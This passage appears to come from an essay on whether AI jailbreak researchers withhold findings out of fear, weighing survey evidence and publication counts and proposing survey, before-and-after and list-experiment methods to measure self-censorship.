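AI researchers are harder to silence, however, because they have more outlets. A physicist in 1940 had few other places to send a paper if a journal held it, while a jailbreaker today can post a result under a pseudonym the same day. Pressure on AI researchers therefore has to work mostly through the consequences they expect after publishing.

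In these respects, AI red-teaming is closer to the early cryptography dispute than to the other two cases. Researchers in both fields faced unclear limits and shared only part of the aim. But red-teamers have so far worried mainly about companies, while cryptographers worried about the state.

### Do red-teamers withhold findings that should be public?

The argument's third step needs two things that the first two steps don't provide. One is evidence that researchers censored themselves over particular findings or planned projects. The other is someone else's judgment of whether publication would have done more good than harm, since a frightened researcher can be wrong about that.

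Computer security has roughly the right kind of evidence. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had faced legal risks in the United States or Britain. The interviews covered 130 projects and incidents. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) explains that some had abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided whole subjects. Others were "stockpiling" flaws, telling nobody what they had found for fear of the legal consequences. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for the stockpile and a promise of silence. The researcher declined but admitted to having considered it.

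Participants mentioned contract law more often than any other legal risk, because research often may breach someone's terms of service. AI red-teamers also depend on terms of service, so the comparison is a good one. But everyone in the main group had already experienced legal risk, so the study can't show how common such self-censorship is, even in computer security.

For AI there is much less to go on. Longpre and colleagues report informal conversations, and Pliny's unverified announcement is a single case.

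There is also good evidence that threats often fail. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 112 security researchers and journalists. After a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work, yet 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their actions. These figures are compatible because a person may refuse to withdraw a finished report and still choose a safer subject next time. One journalist whom criminals had never threatened still avoided writing about certain organisations.

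Not all of the 37% who retracted or changed something were censoring themselves, since in some cases an employer decided for them. Doe and Whittaker recruited people through their own websites and social media, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the profession. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that frightened researchers stay silent. In AI, several organisations kept publishing jailbreak results after Fable 5 was suspended.

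### What publication counts can and can't show

The literature has grown quickly, which one would not expect if fear were stopping most of this research. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) counted papers describing attacks on language models in use. About four in five mention jailbreaking.

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 45 |
| 2024 | 194 |
| 2025 | 365 |
| 2026, incomplete first half | 259 |

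The papers came from a database that doesn't publish its inclusion criteria, so some of the growth may reflect how its curators collect papers. Other counts also suggest growth, though. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes 31 papers from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found preprints shifting towards security risks, among other subjects.

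These counts are decent evidence against the idea that developers' terms have stopped jailbreak research in general. They provide no evidence about the government's order, because they all end before 12 June 2026.

They also can't show whether the most serious findings are published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers make 360 ordinary findings and 10 very serious ones in one year and publish them all. The next year they make 500 ordinary findings and 20 very serious ones, and publish all the ordinary ones but only five of the serious ones. The number of published findings rises by 36%, from 370 to 505, while the share of serious findings that are published falls from 100% to 25%. If nervous researchers switch to milder attacks, as some of Longpre's colleagues reported, their papers on those attacks still add to the total.

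There is no count of the serious findings that people have made. Developers could supply part of it by publishing how many critical jailbreak reports they receive each year and how many of those later become public. That would still leave out findings by people who were too worried to report them.

### Asking researchers directly

No published study appears to have measured self-censorship among AI researchers, including red-teamers. The closest is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which surveyed machine learning researchers about their opinions on openness. It found that 59% supported pre-publication review for work with some chance of causing harm. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought the same about the trained model.

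Those answers make "Have you ever withheld a finding?" a useless survey question for measuring self-censorship. If most researchers approve of holding some things back, those who say yes will mostly be describing precaution. A better anonymous survey would ask about the last finding the respondent didn't publish, whether they thought it should be public, and whether they would have published it if guaranteed not to be punished. It should ask about abandoned projects separately.

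Nonresponse is a bigger problem. The 2021 survey of psychology professors mentioned earlier invited 4,603 people and got 470 replies, or about 10%, according to PsyPost's *Psychology professors often self-censor on controversial topics, study finds*. Yet Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring 'taboo' beliefs, survey finds* (2024) described the result as applying to "most US psychology professors". If 40% of the people who answer a survey with this response rate say they censored themselves, the share among everyone invited could be from 4% to 94%.

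A survey that invites only people who have published jailbreak papers would miss everyone who was frightened off before publishing one. Adding bounty applicants and graduate students in security groups would help more than adding more authors. The field is also small enough that a few background questions might identify a respondent, so the survey should ask as few as possible.

### Comparing preprints before and after 12 June 2026

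Researchers can study self-censorship without relying on self-reports by comparing what people publish before and after a sudden event. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) uses this method to study Hong Kong's national security law, and cites earlier work on how Turkish users' tweets changed after the 2016 coup attempt. The directive against Fable 5 is a reasonable candidate for the same method because it arrived on a known date and surprised most people.

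One could collect jailbreak preprints from the year before and the year after. Graders who don't know the dates would record whether each paper names a commercial model, how serious the result is, and how much detail it gives. Because the field changes quickly anyway, a simple before-and-after comparison isn't enough. Rohner and colleagues dealt with this by comparing more exposed universities with less exposed ones, and American economists with British ones. For jailbreaks, the more exposed group might be researchers in the United States who test American companies' hosted models, and the less exposed group researchers elsewhere who test downloaded ones.

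Several things would still confuse the result:

- Nobody outside could test Fable 5 while it was offline, so papers about it would become rarer even if nobody was afraid.
- Anthropic opened its new cyber reporting programme soon afterwards, which may have encouraged some people to publish and led others to wait for an agreed date.
- Papers posted in June mostly describe work from the spring, and a project that somebody dropped in June might have become a paper only the following year.
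- Many jailbreakers post on social media and never write a preprint.

There may also be too few papers. With 250 before the order and 250 after, about half of them naming a commercial model, the margin of error on the change would be roughly 9 percentage points in either direction. That is more than three times the effect Rohner and colleagues found among economists, and adding a comparison group would widen the margin further. This method could therefore detect a collapse in publication but would probably miss a modest chilling effect.

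### Hiding the answer in a list

A list experiment lets people admit to something without telling the interviewer that they have done it. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this year", and says only how many are true. The other group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one: "I have kept back a finding that I thought should be public, because I feared the reaction." Since the groups are otherwise alike, any difference between their average counts should come from the extra statement.

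In an invented example with 200 people in each group, the first group reports an average of 1.9 true statements and the second 2.2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both.

- **Estimate:** 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3, so about 30% of respondents have kept back a finding out of fear.
- **Standard error:** √(1²/200 + 1²/200) = 0.1.
- **95% interval:** 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or about 10% to 50%.

An interval that wide could mean a minor problem or one that affects half the field. If all 400 people had answered a direct question and 30% had said yes, the interval would run from about 25% to 35%. Getting that precision from the list would take more than 6,000 respondents, which is probably more people than do this kind of work. The list is worth using only if a large share of people would lie in answer to a direct question.

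The method also depends on respondents counting honestly and on the extra statement not changing how they judge the others. If every statement is true of a respondent, her count reveals her answer to the extra one, so the harmless statements should include some that are rarely true. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* notes that most researchers have relied on this simple difference in averages, and calls the practice unsatisfactory.

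In *Handle with Care*, Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2020) used a list experiment and a related technique to ask a large sample of academics about self-plagiarism and data manipulation. They had little confidence in either method afterward and advised researchers to avoid them or use them carefully. Admitting to fear of a company is less shameful than admitting to faking data, so red-teamers may have less need for methods that hide individual answers. A direct anonymous survey seems the better first attempt, perhaps with a list experiment on a random part of the sample to check whether people also hold back in the survey.
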